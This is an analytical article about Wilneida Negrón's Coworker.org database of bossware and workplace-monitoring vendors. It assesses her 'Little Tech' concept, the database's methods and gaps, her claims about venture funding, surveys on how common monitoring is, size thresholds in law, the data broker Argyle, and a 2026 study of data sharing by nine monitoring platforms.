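# Wilneida Negrón's mapping of bossware and the companies that sell employment technology

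## Wilneida Negrón, Coworker.org and how the vendor database was built

Wilneida Negrón is a political scientist who tracks the companies that sell employers software and devices for hiring, monitoring and managing workers. She works at Coworker.org, a U.S. nonprofit that hosts workplace petitions and helps employees organize. Her project there began in 2020 and led to a database of more than 550 workplace technology products, which Coworker.org published in November 2021. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press article, lists her as director of research and policy, while *Wilneida Negrón*, her author page at the economics research group Equitable Growth, lists her as director of worker innovation and impact.

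Negrón came to the subject from philanthropy. At the Ford Foundation, a large American grant-maker, she led strategy across programs on technology, civic engagement, the future of work and mission investing (putting a foundation's own capital into ventures that serve its aims), according to *Who We Are*, Coworker.org's staff page. Her first career was in social work. According to the biography for her *The Human Interface*, she was a therapist for teenagers and families in the court system and taught herself to code because the tools they needed did not exist. Her background in both finance and casework may explain why the database has columns for a product's investors and for whether a worker can correct wrong data.

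The idea for a catalog grew out of petitions. Negrón (2021), in *Little Tech Is Coming for Workers*, counts more than 300,000 low-wage and front-line workers behind some 300 pandemic campaigns on Coworker.org in a single year. When the staff talked with these workers, technology kept coming up: thermal cameras that took their temperature, apps that advanced their wages for a fee, facial recognition between them and their unemployment benefits. The staff started writing the products down. The main publications since then are:

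- November 17, 2021: Coworker.org's *Bossware and Employment Tech Database* (2021), together with Negrón's report *Little Tech Is Coming for Workers*.
- June 18, 2023: Negrón's *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information* (2023), a letter that takes the White House science office through the market vendor by vendor.
- June 3, 2025: Negrón's *Little Tech Goes Global* (2025), a report on six countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia.
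- May 19, 2026: Wonderwell Press' *The Human Interface* (2026), her book for workers who face new technology on the job.

### Bossware, algorithmic management and Little Tech

Bossware is software, or a device, that an employer uses to monitor, score or direct workers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, popularized the word in 2020 in a narrower sense, for computer and phone programs that log which applications and websites a person uses, measure typing and clicking, and take screenshots. Others have since broadened the term. *When Bossware Manages Workers* (2025), from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), also applies it to automated decision systems that help a business manage its existing staff. Munn (2024) points out in *More Than Monitoring* that even the usual narrow definition, software on an employee's computer, leaves out cloud services and the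 contract and temporary workers who are often the ones being monitored.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. One database entry is about an Amazon warehouse system that tracks each worker's pace and, in the words of Amazon's lawyers, "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without a supervisor's input. Amazon says supervisors can override it.

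Negrón coined the term "Little Tech" for the sellers. She defines it as an "unregulated marketplace" of products that collect data about workers at almost every step, from recruitment through safety and benefits to retraining. It includes startups and data brokers, but also Oracle, Thomson Reuters and military suppliers such as FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, and one of her headings reads "Little Tech isn't little." In her account, these businesses all get little attention from outside the trade because the public focuses on Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

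"Little Tech" now also carries a nearly opposite message in American politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that "Little Tech is our term for tech startups." They named bad government policy as the chief threat to such companies and pledged their political efforts to defending them. Negrón had published her version more than two years earlier. A venture-backed startup that scores warehouse staff fits both definitions, but hers also covers Oracle, while theirs includes startups with no workplace product. She wants regulators to pay more attention to Little Tech companies, and the investors want less interference. People of Color in Tech's *Worker Surveillance Tech Is Surging In Global South, Thanks To VC Money* (2025), an article about Coworker.org's research, already mixes the two meanings by crediting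 Andreessen Horowitz with making the term popular.

### How the researchers filled the table

Data collection ran from November 2020 to May 2021. Ayden Férdeline, whose surname is spelled "Federline" in the 2021 report, researched the products, built the table and helped with the analysis. He later chaired a panel on workplace surveillance at the 2023 Mozilla Festival, according to Humanity in Action, which lists him as a Landecker Fellow.

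Each row is a product, so one company can have several. Amazon has at least seven, ranging from Connect, a call-center platform it sells to other businesses, to systems it runs only in its own warehouses. In her account of the method, Negrón counts 550 products, "not the companies that created them." This is the description to follow, although a looser one, "more than 550 tech products, companies, and investors," appears in her summary and in *The Long Shadow of Workplace Surveillance*, an essay she wrote with Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

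The researchers relied on published information and did not install or audit the products. They took investor data from Crunchbase, a commercial directory of startups and their funding. They used Google Play listings, which cover only Android devices, to identify the permissions an app requests and the phone hardware it uses. For privacy, they read vendors' published privacy statements, terms of service and occasional impact assessments. Many rows also link to press coverage and to customer stories on the vendor's website.

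The list has loose boundaries. Negrón left out Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Airbnb, partly because she wanted products that had reached workplaces in the previous year or two. She acknowledges that hundreds more products are missing, including some from outside the United States, though the list does include at least one foreign product, Abeja, a Japanese system that analyzes camera footage in shops.

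The researchers stopped collecting, in her words, "once we felt we had sufficient evidence of the pervasiveness of Little Tech" and a good picture of the investors behind it. That is a reasonable way for a campaigning organization with a small staff to work, and she is open about it. But the researchers set out to show that such products were everywhere, and they neither counted the whole market nor drew a random sample from it. The figure of 550 is therefore a minimum for how many products existed, and percentages calculated from the table apply only to the products listed in it.

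### Four categories, and where monitoring falls

Férdeline and Negrón sorted the products by the part of working life that each one affects most.

| Category | Typical products | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Fever checks, symptom questionnaires, contact tracing, social-distancing enforcement | 40% |
| Labor, job market and workplace optimization | Hiring software, gig-work platforms, retraining, automation | 38% |
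| Workplace performance and productivity monitoring | Keystroke and screen logging, productivity scores, social media monitoring, scheduling | No separate figure |
| Workplace benefits, health and well-being | Wage advances, mindfulness and therapy apps | No separate figure |

The last two categories together make up the remaining 22 percent. Productivity monitoring, which is what most people understand by bossware, is therefore a minority of the database, even though the title includes the word "Bossware". It accounts for at most about 120 products if each product is counted once. Negrón notes that some products could fit two categories. For example, a location tracker bought to keep people six feet apart can later be used to measure how fast they walk. Counting such products twice would raise productivity monitoring's share somewhat, but not to a majority, since she singles out safety and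 optimization as the purposes of most products.

Some monitoring products are also listed under other categories. The table classes AiRISTA Flow, a wearable tag that continuously tracks a worker's movements, as a safety product. The sorting is inconsistent too. Amazon's cashierless Go stores appear under workplace safety, although the entry is about eliminating cashiers' jobs, while AiFi, which "essentially clones" those stores according to its entry, appears under labor market optimization. Amazon's scheme to reward warehouse workers with digital currency for virtual pets is also listed under safety. A few such cases would not greatly change the 40 percent share, but they are a reason to treat it as approximate.

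Luke Munn, a researcher at the University of Queensland, has made the most direct criticism of the list. In *Expansive and Invasive* (2024), he calls it laudable but objects that it puts in-house Amazon tools, mere patents, a background-check service and the video-call program Zoom side by side, with "no way to compare and contrast products." He instead maps a much smaller set of monitoring programs by how far each intrudes on a person's privacy and how many functions it has.

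He is right that the table mixes different kinds of products, and anyone who cites 550 as the number of employee-monitoring programs has misread it. But Negrón set out to chart a market that affects workers from the job application onward, so background checks belong in it. The complaint about comparison goes too far, because every row has the same 52 fields and a reader can set any two products side by side, though the fields may not contain enough information to compare them.

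### The ActivTrak row

The database's row for ActivTrak, a program that records what people do on their work computers, lists Birch Grove Software as the parent company, Sapphire Ventures and Elsewhere Partners as investors, and seven customers, including the Royal Air Force. The researchers entered mouse and keyboard under hardware, and viewing the screen under permissions. The program runs on devices that the employer provides, captures location, and leaves each worker readily identifiable, but it collects data only during work and has no facial recognition.

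In the blunter entries on workers' rights, the researchers recorded that informed consent is not obtained and that workers are "obliged or pressured" to use the tool. They also recorded that workers can see and correct their data but have no safe and fair way to bring a grievance about it, and that the vendor shares no data with third parties. Oddly, in the last entry, on discrimination potential, they wrote that ActivTrak "collects very little personal information" and is unlikely to contribute to discriminatory decisions.

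Nineteen months later, in the White House letter, Negrón called the same vendor "highly-intrusive." She wrote that it was one of the first to log keystrokes and was now rebranding itself to "fly under the radar."

The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The row is probably too favorable to ActivTrak, and the letter is probably too harsh about the product as it stood by then. Working from vendors' marketing in 2020, EFF found that ActivTrak offered activity logs, screenshots and a mode that workers could not see. It warned that screenshots pick up medical and banking details along with the work, so the row is hard to defend even if "personal information" means only the things discrimination law covers, such as health or race. But EFF did not list keystroke logging among ActivTrak's features, and the company advertises that it records no keystrokes or video and does not use the camera.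 Munn places the program in the middle of his map as "soft bossware." He does not think the company's claims clear it, because the software still tracks web activity and can send managers automatic alerts. It is much less intrusive than Teramind, a rival that logs keystrokes and shows live screens.

The same favorable sentence about "very little personal information" appears in the row for ADP, a payroll and personnel company, even though ADP keeps workers' biometric data until their employment ends, according to an earlier field in that row. It also appears in the row for Abeja, whose cameras estimate the age and gender of shoppers. The researchers seem to have picked from a short list of stock answers, which is a normal way to fill 550 rows in seven months. A stock answer in the table deserves less weight than a specific one, such as the name of an investor.

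### What public documents can establish

The first ten rows, from Abeja to Alcatraz AI, contain 520 fields. In 121 of them, or 23 percent, the entry is "Unknown" or "Insufficient information," sometimes with a remark attached. ActivTrak has nine such fields. Agot, a startup whose cameras monitor restaurant kitchens, has 28, more than half its row. If anything, the count understates the missing information, because Affectiva, which sells software for reading emotions from faces, has only two such fields, but the researchers put "N/A" in most of its others. Ten rows are a small sample, and later rows may differ.

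The table is fairly strong on the business side of each product but weak on what happens to the data. Only one of the ten rows lacks information about who funds the product, but seven lack information about how long the vendor keeps data, and eight about which software development kits (SDKs) the product contains. SDKs are ready-made pieces of other companies' code and a common way for apps to send data elsewhere.

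Public documents can show what a vendor sells, which customers it advertises, which permissions its Android app requests and what it has promised about privacy. They can also show that a vendor has published no such promise, as with AiFi, for which the researchers found no public privacy policy.

The database entries are a poor guide to what goes on inside a workplace. Most of the vendors that EFF examined let the employer decide whether the software is visible, so a worker at one firm may have agreed to it while a worker at another does not know it is there. A single "no" for consent in the vendor's row cannot cover both. A search of websites also cannot establish that a vendor has no rules against discriminatory use, only that it has not published any. For ActivTrak the researchers wrote that "no guidelines" prohibit such use, while for Alcatraz AI they wrote, more accurately, "no public-facing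 guidelines." Negrón's broader finding that most products in the database lack safeguards against discrimination has the same limitation.

A vendor's statement that it does not share data may also be untrue. In 2026 researchers from several universities ran a test that Coworker.org had not. As Bussewitz describes it, they signed up as an employer for nine monitoring platforms, logged in as a worker and captured what the apps sent out. All nine passed identifying details to outside companies, in some cases possibly against their own privacy policies, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *'Bossware' Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*. ActivTrak was not among the nine, so its entry may be accurate, but reading its privacy policy is not enough to confirm that.

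In 2021, Negrón argued that workers' own accounts were needed to show how employers use bossware and other employment technology, including in ways the vendor never advertised. Coworker.org invites those accounts through an anonymous online survey, *Your Experience with Bossware and Employment Tech*.

No one appears to have revised the table since its release. A copy from May 2024 is still dated November 17, 2021. It still gives the status "In Use" to a university's Covid-19 contact-tracing app and to Amazon's program for testing its warehouse workers for the virus. In August 2026, Coworker.org's survey page still gave the total as "more than 550."

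## Claims about venture funding and growth during the pandemic

Negrón attributes the spread of these products partly to investors. In her 2021 report, she argues that investors moved into riskier assets when the economy was unpredictable, including venture capital, which is money put into young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. They wanted high returns, competed for the same startups and closed deals quickly, which left little time to check what a product might do to workers. The pandemic also gave employers reasons to buy these products, such as taking temperatures at the door or keeping track of people at home, and subscriptions then tied employers to their vendors.

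Negrón's main example of a fast investor is Tiger Global Management, a New York firm that is part hedge fund and part private equity (a business that buys large stakes in established companies). Tiger Global managed $65 billion, and Negrón describes it as the dominant technology investor of the time. It closed deals very fast and then mostly left the companies alone, though it paid for them to consult Bain & Co. She also cites Amnesty International's finding that only one of the world's 50 largest venture firms had a process for examining human rights risks. This is good evidence that venture firms did not examine these risks, but it does not establish that startups with more careful investors treat workers any better.

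The last step in Negrón's argument is to infer that employers get locked in to the products they buy. Her only evidence is that 74 percent of the listed products, or roughly 400, are platforms, meaning a base for several applications that the vendor usually sells by subscription. But the database has no column for price, contract length or how many customers leave. Top10VPN's *Employee Monitoring Software Demand up 60% since 2019*, a study by a website that reviews privacy software, offers some support, finding that eight of the ten most sought-after monitoring tools came with discounts for annual or lifetime purchase. Still, an employer can drop a screen-logging program when its annual subscription ends. Lock-in is more plausible for payroll systems, because moving years of records to a competitor is a nuisance.

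### What the investment figures measure

Negrón gives three main figures for the boom:

- Venture firms were on course to raise more than $100 billion in 2021, which would have been a record.
- Venture investment rose by over 150 percent in the first half of 2021.
- Hedge funds took part in 770 private deals worth $153 billion, against $96 billion in 2020.

Negrón calls the hedge fund increase "almost double," but it is about 59 percent. The $153 billion is the total value of the deals, so it includes money from any other investors.

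The larger problem is that these figures cover technology investment in general, including companies that have nothing to do with managing workers. Money was plentiful in 2021, and some of it probably reached bossware vendors, but the figures don't show how much or whether those vendors did better than other startups.

Negrón (2022) repeated the argument the following March in *The Next Tech Boom*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, without adding figures. She had written in the report that many people said only the dot-com boom of the late 1990s could match the current one, but in the essay she wrote that many said the current one exceeded it. The essay is more useful on remedies, since she proposes that workers, including those inside technology companies, take part in the checks and impact assessments that investors had skipped.

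The *Bossware and Employment Tech Database* has an investor column that links particular products to their backers. It lists Innovation Works and Hustle Fund as investors in Agot, the startup with cameras in restaurant kitchens. The Carlyle Group, a large private equity firm, backs Agility, a Net Health program that hospitals use to manage employee health. Greylock and Qualcomm Ventures backed AiFi, which builds shops without cashiers. Greylock is also one of eleven funds that Negrón criticizes by name for backing problematic products with limited checks. Another is Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later used the term "Little Tech" to rally support for startups.

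The column also shows where her explanation does not apply. Of the first nine products in the table, six have named outside investors. ADP is publicly listed, New Mexico State University made its own contact-tracing app, and the researchers could not find out who funds AiRISTA Flow. The researchers marked only one of the six with investors, Agot, as having emerged during the pandemic. Nine rows are too few to generalize from. The column also omits amounts and dates, so a reader cannot tell how much Carlyle invested, or whether it did so during the boom or well before it.

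To measure funding for monitoring vendors alone, a researcher would need a fixed list of vendors, chosen by what they sell rather than how new they are, and the date and size of each funding round, going back several years before 2020. The researcher would then compare the yearly totals with venture investment as a whole. Crunchbase, where Coworker.org's researchers got their investor names, would be a sensible place to start. Companies such as Oracle would be harder to handle because they sell many things besides monitoring. Nobody appears to have published these yearly totals for 2021, 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether investment in these vendors has grown since Negrón wrote.

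Investors can also help pay for workplace monitoring by funding the employers that buy it, and even a good data series on venture funding for vendors would miss that money. Gopuff, a grocery-delivery startup, had raised $3.4 billion by June 2021. Negrón found a customer story on the website of Solink, a camera company, about how Gopuff uses Solink's system in its warehouses to spot "unproductive activities" as well as theft.

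### How new the products were

Negrón writes that 31 percent of the products emerged between 2020 and 2021 and that "the rest were developed between 2018 and 2020." The 31 percent figure, about 170 products, may well be right, because the database has a column for whether each one emerged during Covid-19. But the claim about the rest cannot be right. ADP has processed payrolls since 1949, and its personnel software first appeared before 2018. The researchers only marked such products "No" in the pandemic column, which doesn't show when they were launched.

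The 31 percent does not measure growth. The researchers looked for products that had recently reached workplaces, so new ones were more likely to be listed. They also have no comparable list from 2017 or 2019. Products that launched and failed before the list was compiled would be missing, which makes the latest period look busier than earlier ones.

The figure also mixes two kinds of product, pandemic health tools and software for monitoring people who work from home. Of the first nine products in the table, the researchers marked three as having emerged during the pandemic: the New Mexico State app, AiRISTA Flow's location tags and Agot's kitchen cameras. None of the three monitors people working from home. ActivTrak, which does, was already on the market. If the rest of the table is similar, many of the new products were a response to the virus, while remote monitoring grew mainly because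 employers bought existing software. Sorting the whole table by category and by the pandemic column would test this.

### What happened to the two kinds of product

The health tools are harder to follow. In 2021, Negrón complained that most of them, including the BioButton and a face scanner called FaceDeep 3 IRT, had not changed since the first wave, even though U.S. health authorities had revised their guidance on how the virus spreads. No one seems to have counted how many employers still use these tools. Their prospects probably differ. The New Mexico State app had little purpose outside an epidemic, and under its privacy policy all data was to be deleted after 14 days. AiRISTA Flow's tag, which continuously tracks where staff are, remains useful to an employer after the virus is gone. Since safety products make up 40 percent of the list, the number of products still in use could be well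 below 550.

Interest in remote-work monitoring lasted longer. Top10VPN tracked web searches for more than 200 terms related to monitoring software and compared them with the monthly average for 2019. Searches were 75 percent above that average in March 2020, and they averaged 57 percent above it in 2021, 58 percent in 2022 and 49 percent in the first half of 2023. These figures show real growth since before the pandemic, but only in interest, because a search for Hubstaff could come from a worried employee as easily as from a manager about to buy it.

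The best-known figure for actual use comes from Gartner, a business research company. Turner (2022) wrote on Gartner's website that the number of large employers tracking their workers had doubled since the start of the pandemic (*The Right Way to Monitor Your Employee Productivity*). AARP, an American organization for older people, put the figure at 60 percent and attributed it to a 2021 survey of 101 organizations. A few months later, a Gartner vice president described the change as a rise from one-third to two-thirds of medium-to-large companies (Axios, *Remote workers are increasingly surveilled, as manager paranoia surges*, 2022). Even a random sample of 101 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is too small to explain a doubling, but the exact percentages are unreliable, and they leave out small employers.

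Other surveys from the time had similar results. IT Pro's *What has the move to remote working meant for employee monitoring?* cites one in which 48 percent of senior IT decision-makers reported requests to increase monitoring since the pandemic began. In another, one in four small and medium-sized British businesses had introduced monitoring software in that time. The article also quotes experts who advise caution about such numbers.

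Employers also still have a reason to buy remote monitoring tools. The share of EU workplaces where some employees regularly work from home rose from 13 percent in 2019 to 23 percent in 2024, according to EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*, which covers more than 41,000 workplaces. These figures measure home working, not monitoring, but they suggest that the market for remote monitoring did not depend on lockdowns.

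Monitoring was also spreading before Covid-19. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), a report by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, cites surveys of American union organizers about unionization elections. Employers used electronic surveillance in 14 percent of these elections in 1999–2003 and in 32 percent in 2016–2021. Most of the second period came before the pandemic. Negrón is probably right that the pandemic accelerated the use of bossware, but the trend had begun years earlier, when venture money was less abundant.

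### How common monitoring is now

More recent surveys are larger and more careful, but they mostly measure how many workers or firms are affected at one moment. Hertel-Fernandez designed a national survey of American workers for his 2024 report. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes answers from managers in six countries. Eurofound's *A new world of work* and Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* report results from surveys of European workers.

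| Source | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | More than 6,000 mid-level managers | At least one of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | 90% of firms in the U.S., 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | 1,273 U.S. workers, July 2024 | Any electronic monitoring that the worker reported | 68% of workers |
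| Digital Watch | More than 70,000 EU workers, 2024–2025 | Tracking of working hours | 37% of workers |
| Eurofound | European workers | A computer program that monitors performance to some or a large extent | 17% of workers |

Much of the spread in estimates of adoption comes from differing definitions. The OECD survey counts a firm as an adopter if it uses software to assign shifts, which few people would call surveillance, and the OECD attributes its high totals to this broad definition. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) compared European surveys that differed in both whom they asked and what they counted. A survey of firms put the use of algorithmic management at 14.5 percent, while Eurobarometer, which polls individuals, put it at 51.3 percent. Workers' answers can also be unreliable because, as Hertel-Fernandez points out, people may not know about software that runs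 out of sight, or may assume it is there when it is not.

None of these results can be compared with an older one to calculate a growth rate. Gartner's 60 percent is a share of large employers, while Hertel-Fernandez's 68 percent is a share of workers. The surveys do confirm that these tools are common in American workplaces, which the database could only suggest.

Hertel-Fernandez's findings give less support to Negrón's emphasis on low-wage workers. He found similar levels of monitoring at every level of weekly earnings, though the specific forms vary. His findings give more support to her concern about race, with 82 percent of Black workers and 73 percent of Hispanic workers reporting some monitoring, compared with 65 percent of white workers. He attributes the gap to the occupations and industries in which each group works.

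### Size thresholds in law

Negrón argues that the market moves too fast for laws that apply only to companies above a certain size. Many proposals aimed at Big Tech take this approach, which she calls "wait to get big." By the time a company qualifies, she argues, employers already depend on its product. Her example is the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, a Democratic bill in the U.S. Congress on automated decision-making that died in a Senate committee. She describes it as covering companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue or data on more than 100 million people.

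Negrón contrasts this with Argyle, an employment data broker, which is a company that gathers workers' job and pay records and sells access to them. Argyle claimed to have records on 80 percent of gig workers, which she puts at more than 40 million Americans, while its estimated revenue was under $30 million. By her account, the bill would not have covered Argyle on either count.

But her account of the bill is wrong. Its data threshold was one million consumers or devices, not 100 million, and it separately covered data brokers of any size. If Argyle's claim about its records was true, the bill would have applied to it. Her argument works better for a young vendor whose software scores 20,000 warehouse workers. That vendor is not a data broker and falls below both limits, but its scores can lead to people losing their jobs.

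Some opponents of the bill shared her objection. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, New (2019) complained that the bill targeted only large firms, although small ones could do as much harm. He also thought it held algorithms to a different standard from humans, so he was not asking for stricter regulation in general.

Existing laws have a related gap, which depends on the size of the employer rather than the vendor. California's privacy law gives workers rights over their data only if the employer meets conditions that include size and revenue, according to California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026). The state's warehouse quota law excludes workers at distribution centers with fewer than 100 employees. A worker at a small warehouse can therefore have less protection than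 one at a large warehouse that uses the same software.

There is still a reasonable case for thresholds. Impact assessments and audits cost a ten-person startup nearly as much as they cost Oracle, which already has lawyers. Rules without an exemption could therefore protect big vendors from competition. Andreessen and Horowitz, who consider bad government policy the main threat to startups, make the general version of this argument, and they have an obvious financial interest in it. Thresholds also help understaffed regulators concentrate on the companies that affect the most people, and Negrón describes the American agencies as underfunded after decades of neglect. Monitoring is also more common at large employers. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 88 percent of workers in organizations with at least 1,000 people reported it, compared with 43 percent in those with fewer than ten.

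Negrón replies that early rules work better because small companies adapt to them quickly, whereas Facebook and Google have sidestepped Europe's privacy law. This is plausible, since a startup has less old code and fewer contracts to change, but she cites no study for it. The 43 percent is also too high to justify leaving small employers out altogether.

Revenue is the weakest of the possible tests because it is a poor measure of how many workers a product affects or what it can do to them. A threshold based on the number of workers' records would cover a company like Argyle. For software that helps decide who gets hired, disciplined or fired, lawmakers could give every vendor basic duties, such as notifying workers and letting them correct errors, and require expensive audits only of larger companies. That would address most of Negrón's concern without requiring as much paperwork from a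 new startup as from Oracle.

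## What the vendors collect from workers and where the data goes

Negrón argues that Little Tech companies treat workers' data as a commodity. In her account, a product first records data about a worker. The vendor or the employer adds information from elsewhere, and software turns the combined data into a score or a prediction. Another company may then get the data by buying it from the vendor or by buying the vendor itself.

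Older products logged hours, keystrokes and website visits. Negrón wrote in 2021 that companies began collecting workers' symptoms, temperatures, breathing and heart rates, facial scans and medical test results during the pandemic. She also noticed patents for measuring emotion, stress and anxiety at work, though a patent shows only that a company wants to protect an idea. By 2023 she was citing a webcam system from Teleperformance, a call-center company, for staff who work at home. It recognizes the worker's face, tags the location and checks at random for "breaches" such as a stranger at the desk or a mobile phone in use. *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes an October 2026 California report that adds eye movement, gait and voice to the list of data such systems can record.

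Employers' software can include outside records about a person's past. Secure Store, an Appriss Retail product, puts criminal justice data into a platform that companies and police can use to manage safety and prevent fraud. Negrón worries about discrimination, since an employer could hold a prison record against someone whose current work is fine.

Many vendors in the database have privacy policies that reserve the right to treat worker data as an asset in a merger, bankruptcy or sale. Negrón names Target, Best Buy, Walgreens and Marriott among the employers that use these vendors' products. She calls the clause a widespread industry practice, so it is weak evidence that any particular vendor plans to profit from the data. But a buyer may want the data for purposes workers never agreed to.

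Only 35 percent of the listed products, or about 190, had any information available about their privacy policy and data-sharing arrangements. That figure probably understates disclosure by vendors on the open market, because the list also includes patents and in-house Amazon tools, which wouldn't be expected to have a public policy. The lack of this information also doesn't show that a vendor passes data on. Negrón's finding about sale clauses can only come from the minority of products whose terms her team could read.

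### Argyle and the trade in pay records

Argyle, an employment data broker that started in 2018, is Negrón's most detailed example of a business built on worker data. Lenders, loan servicers and insurers use its records to check people's incomes. According to Negrón, the company told investors that its clients were largely payday loan providers, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. Argyle said it had access to data on workers at Amazon, Walmart, Kroger, Starbucks and the U.S. Postal Service, among others.

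Negrón's summary repeats as fact Argyle's claim to have records on 80 percent of gig workers. The company also claimed to have records on 15 percent of "deskless" workers, such as FedEx staff. A three-year-old company probably did not hold files on so many people. The 80 percent may instead be the share of gig workers at companies whose systems Argyle could connect to once a worker logged in.

In early 2021, workers across the United States received emails offering to buy those logins, according to Vice's *‘Phishing’ Sites Buying Workplace Login Details Linked to Well-Funded Startup*. The sender, an organization called Workplace Unite, offered $500 for the username and password to a workplace account, plus $25 for every month the login kept working. A similar site, Workers Unite, offered a single payment of $100. Krebs on Security (2021), a cybersecurity news site, described the same $500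 offer in an article about Argyle and the value of payroll data.

Negrón writes that Argyle "was found to be breaking U.S. anti-hacking laws." Her only source is the Vice article, and a magazine cannot make a legal finding. She also quotes an Argyle job advertisement that asked for experience in reverse engineering apps and getting past captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. She thinks it suggests "scraping/stealing" data. The advertisement does suggest that Argyle wanted to collect data from systems whose owners were trying to prevent it, but it is less clear that this is theft, because the worker may have given permission.

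According to Krebs on Security, Argyle said its purpose was to let people with several jobs pool their gig work data in one place and so improve their access to credit and employment. This could help a driver who earns money through three apps and has no single payslip to show a lender. But in 2019 Argyle's founders told an interviewer that they also wanted to cover a worker's typical hours, career path and "reputation," and a lender does not need someone's reputation to verify their income.

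Negrón predicted that Argyle's data would be used for "extreme vetting" of low-wage and immigrant workers, but in the case study she doesn't name an employer that had used it that way. Her more immediate objection is about who controls the records. Companies such as Gridwise and Stoovo, which analyze gig workers' trips and earnings, get data through Argyle and compete with projects in which workers collect and pool their own data. This evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, so it doesn't reliably show how Argyle operates today.

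### The 2023 letter to the White House

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for public comments on automated surveillance and management of workers. Negrón's reply, the *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information*, updates her map of the market and groups about twenty vendors by what they do with data. "Listening" tools, one of the newer groups, gauge employees' moods and relationships from surveys or messages.

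| Group | Example | Function that Negrón describes | What she leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening tools | Prodoscore | Maps how employees are connected, how they communicate and how much they influence each other | Whether employers could use it to detect organizing |
| Computer vision | Invisible AI | Uses cameras to follow workers' body movements during assembly | Nothing specific |
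| Wearables | Modjoul | Sends real-time alerts meant to prevent muscle and joint injuries | Nothing specific |
| Data brokers | Claro | Combines billions of data points to estimate the risk that workers will leave | How it gathers public records and models them |
| Risk scoring | Veriato Cerebral | Updates a risk score for each worker every day | Which other data may affect the score |

Most of the descriptions come from the vendors' own marketing, and vendors have a reason to exaggerate how well their products work. Parts of the letter also read like working notes. Negrón lists Forcepoint, a risk-scoring vendor, twice in nearly the same words and writes several times that more research is needed.

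Veriato Cerebral monitors employees' chats, emails, web browsing and file transfers, and combines the data into a daily score. Its stated purpose is to detect "insider threats," such as an employee who copies confidential files, but Negrón writes that employers can customize such systems to look for whatever behavior concerns them, including lateness and low productivity. When nobody outside the vendor knows how the software calculates a score, a worker will find it much harder to dispute than a record of arriving late.

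In 2021 the credit bureau Equifax bought Appriss Insights, a data broker that ran what Negrón calls the country's most comprehensive source of incarceration and justice data about individuals. Equifax added the data to a platform that employers use for "Workplace Safety" screening and employment verification. This supports her concerns about data being combined and resold, although these records came from jails and courts, not from software that monitors workers.

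The evidence on union organizing is weaker. In one passage of the *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information*, Negrón states as fact that companies use predictive systems to identify workers "at risk of unionizing," but she names no vendor there. Her closest example is Prodoscore, whose map of relationships "could be problematic for detecting organizing in the workplace." An employer could plausibly use the map to find the people at the center of a union drive, but she gives no instance of one doing so. Her 2021 report cites a better source, a 2020 article in the online technology magazine OneZero about companies that use employee surveys to predict and suppress organizing.

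ActivTrak is the only vendor Negrón accuses of rebranding. In the two years before the letter, it had become more vocal about privacy and set up a Productivity Lab to study workplace trends. These moves could be cosmetic or reflect changes to the product, and Negrón recommends checking what the company says. Aware collects data on workers' productivity and sentiment and presents this as empathetic listening. Its example shows that friendly language was common in the market, but not that Aware had changed its image.

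After two years of trying to learn about the products from websites, Negrón asked OSTP to bring vendors together and get them to explain what they collect. She also wanted outside evaluations of the products and research on how risk scoring affects groups that discrimination law protects.

### What nine platforms sent to outside companies

The best test of the data-sharing part of Negrón's argument is *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026), a traffic study of nine platforms: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. The team came from Northeastern, Vanderbilt, Columbia and the University of California, Berkeley.

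According to Northeastern Global News' *Companies share workers’ information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026), the researchers used boss and worker accounts on each platform and intercepted its internet traffic with HTTP Toolkit, an open-source program. This showed which outside companies received data and what the data contained. The researchers also read the vendors' privacy policies and terms of service.

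The study's website, also titled *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), has the main results:

- The identifying data that all nine platforms sent out included names, email addresses and employers' names. The researchers counted 121 separate instances, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company.
- The platforms sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses, device details and pages visited, to 145 outside domains in total. The number for each platform ranged from 14 to 54.
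- Three of the nine can track a worker's precise location at any time, even when the app is in the background.

Some accounts of the study overstate these results. Northeastern University's press release described the recipients as "hundreds" of data brokers and big technology companies, and the Associated Press used the same number. But there were only 145 domains, and they belong to fewer than 145 companies, since Google owns both google.com and googletagmanager.com. Of the 121 instances, 76 involved managers' accounts and 45 involved ordinary workers'. News articles also reported that three apps require access to a phone's motion sensors before a worker can clock in, but the press release has the more careful version, that employers can set the apps to require it.

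Many of the recipients provide routine services, such as payment processing (Stripe) and customer support (Intercom). According to heise online's *Study shows*, Firebase Crashlytics, a free crash-reporting tool for app developers, sends data to Google by default. Some of the traffic may therefore come from developers who never changed a setting, which would make it less sinister, though the worker's details would still have left the platform.

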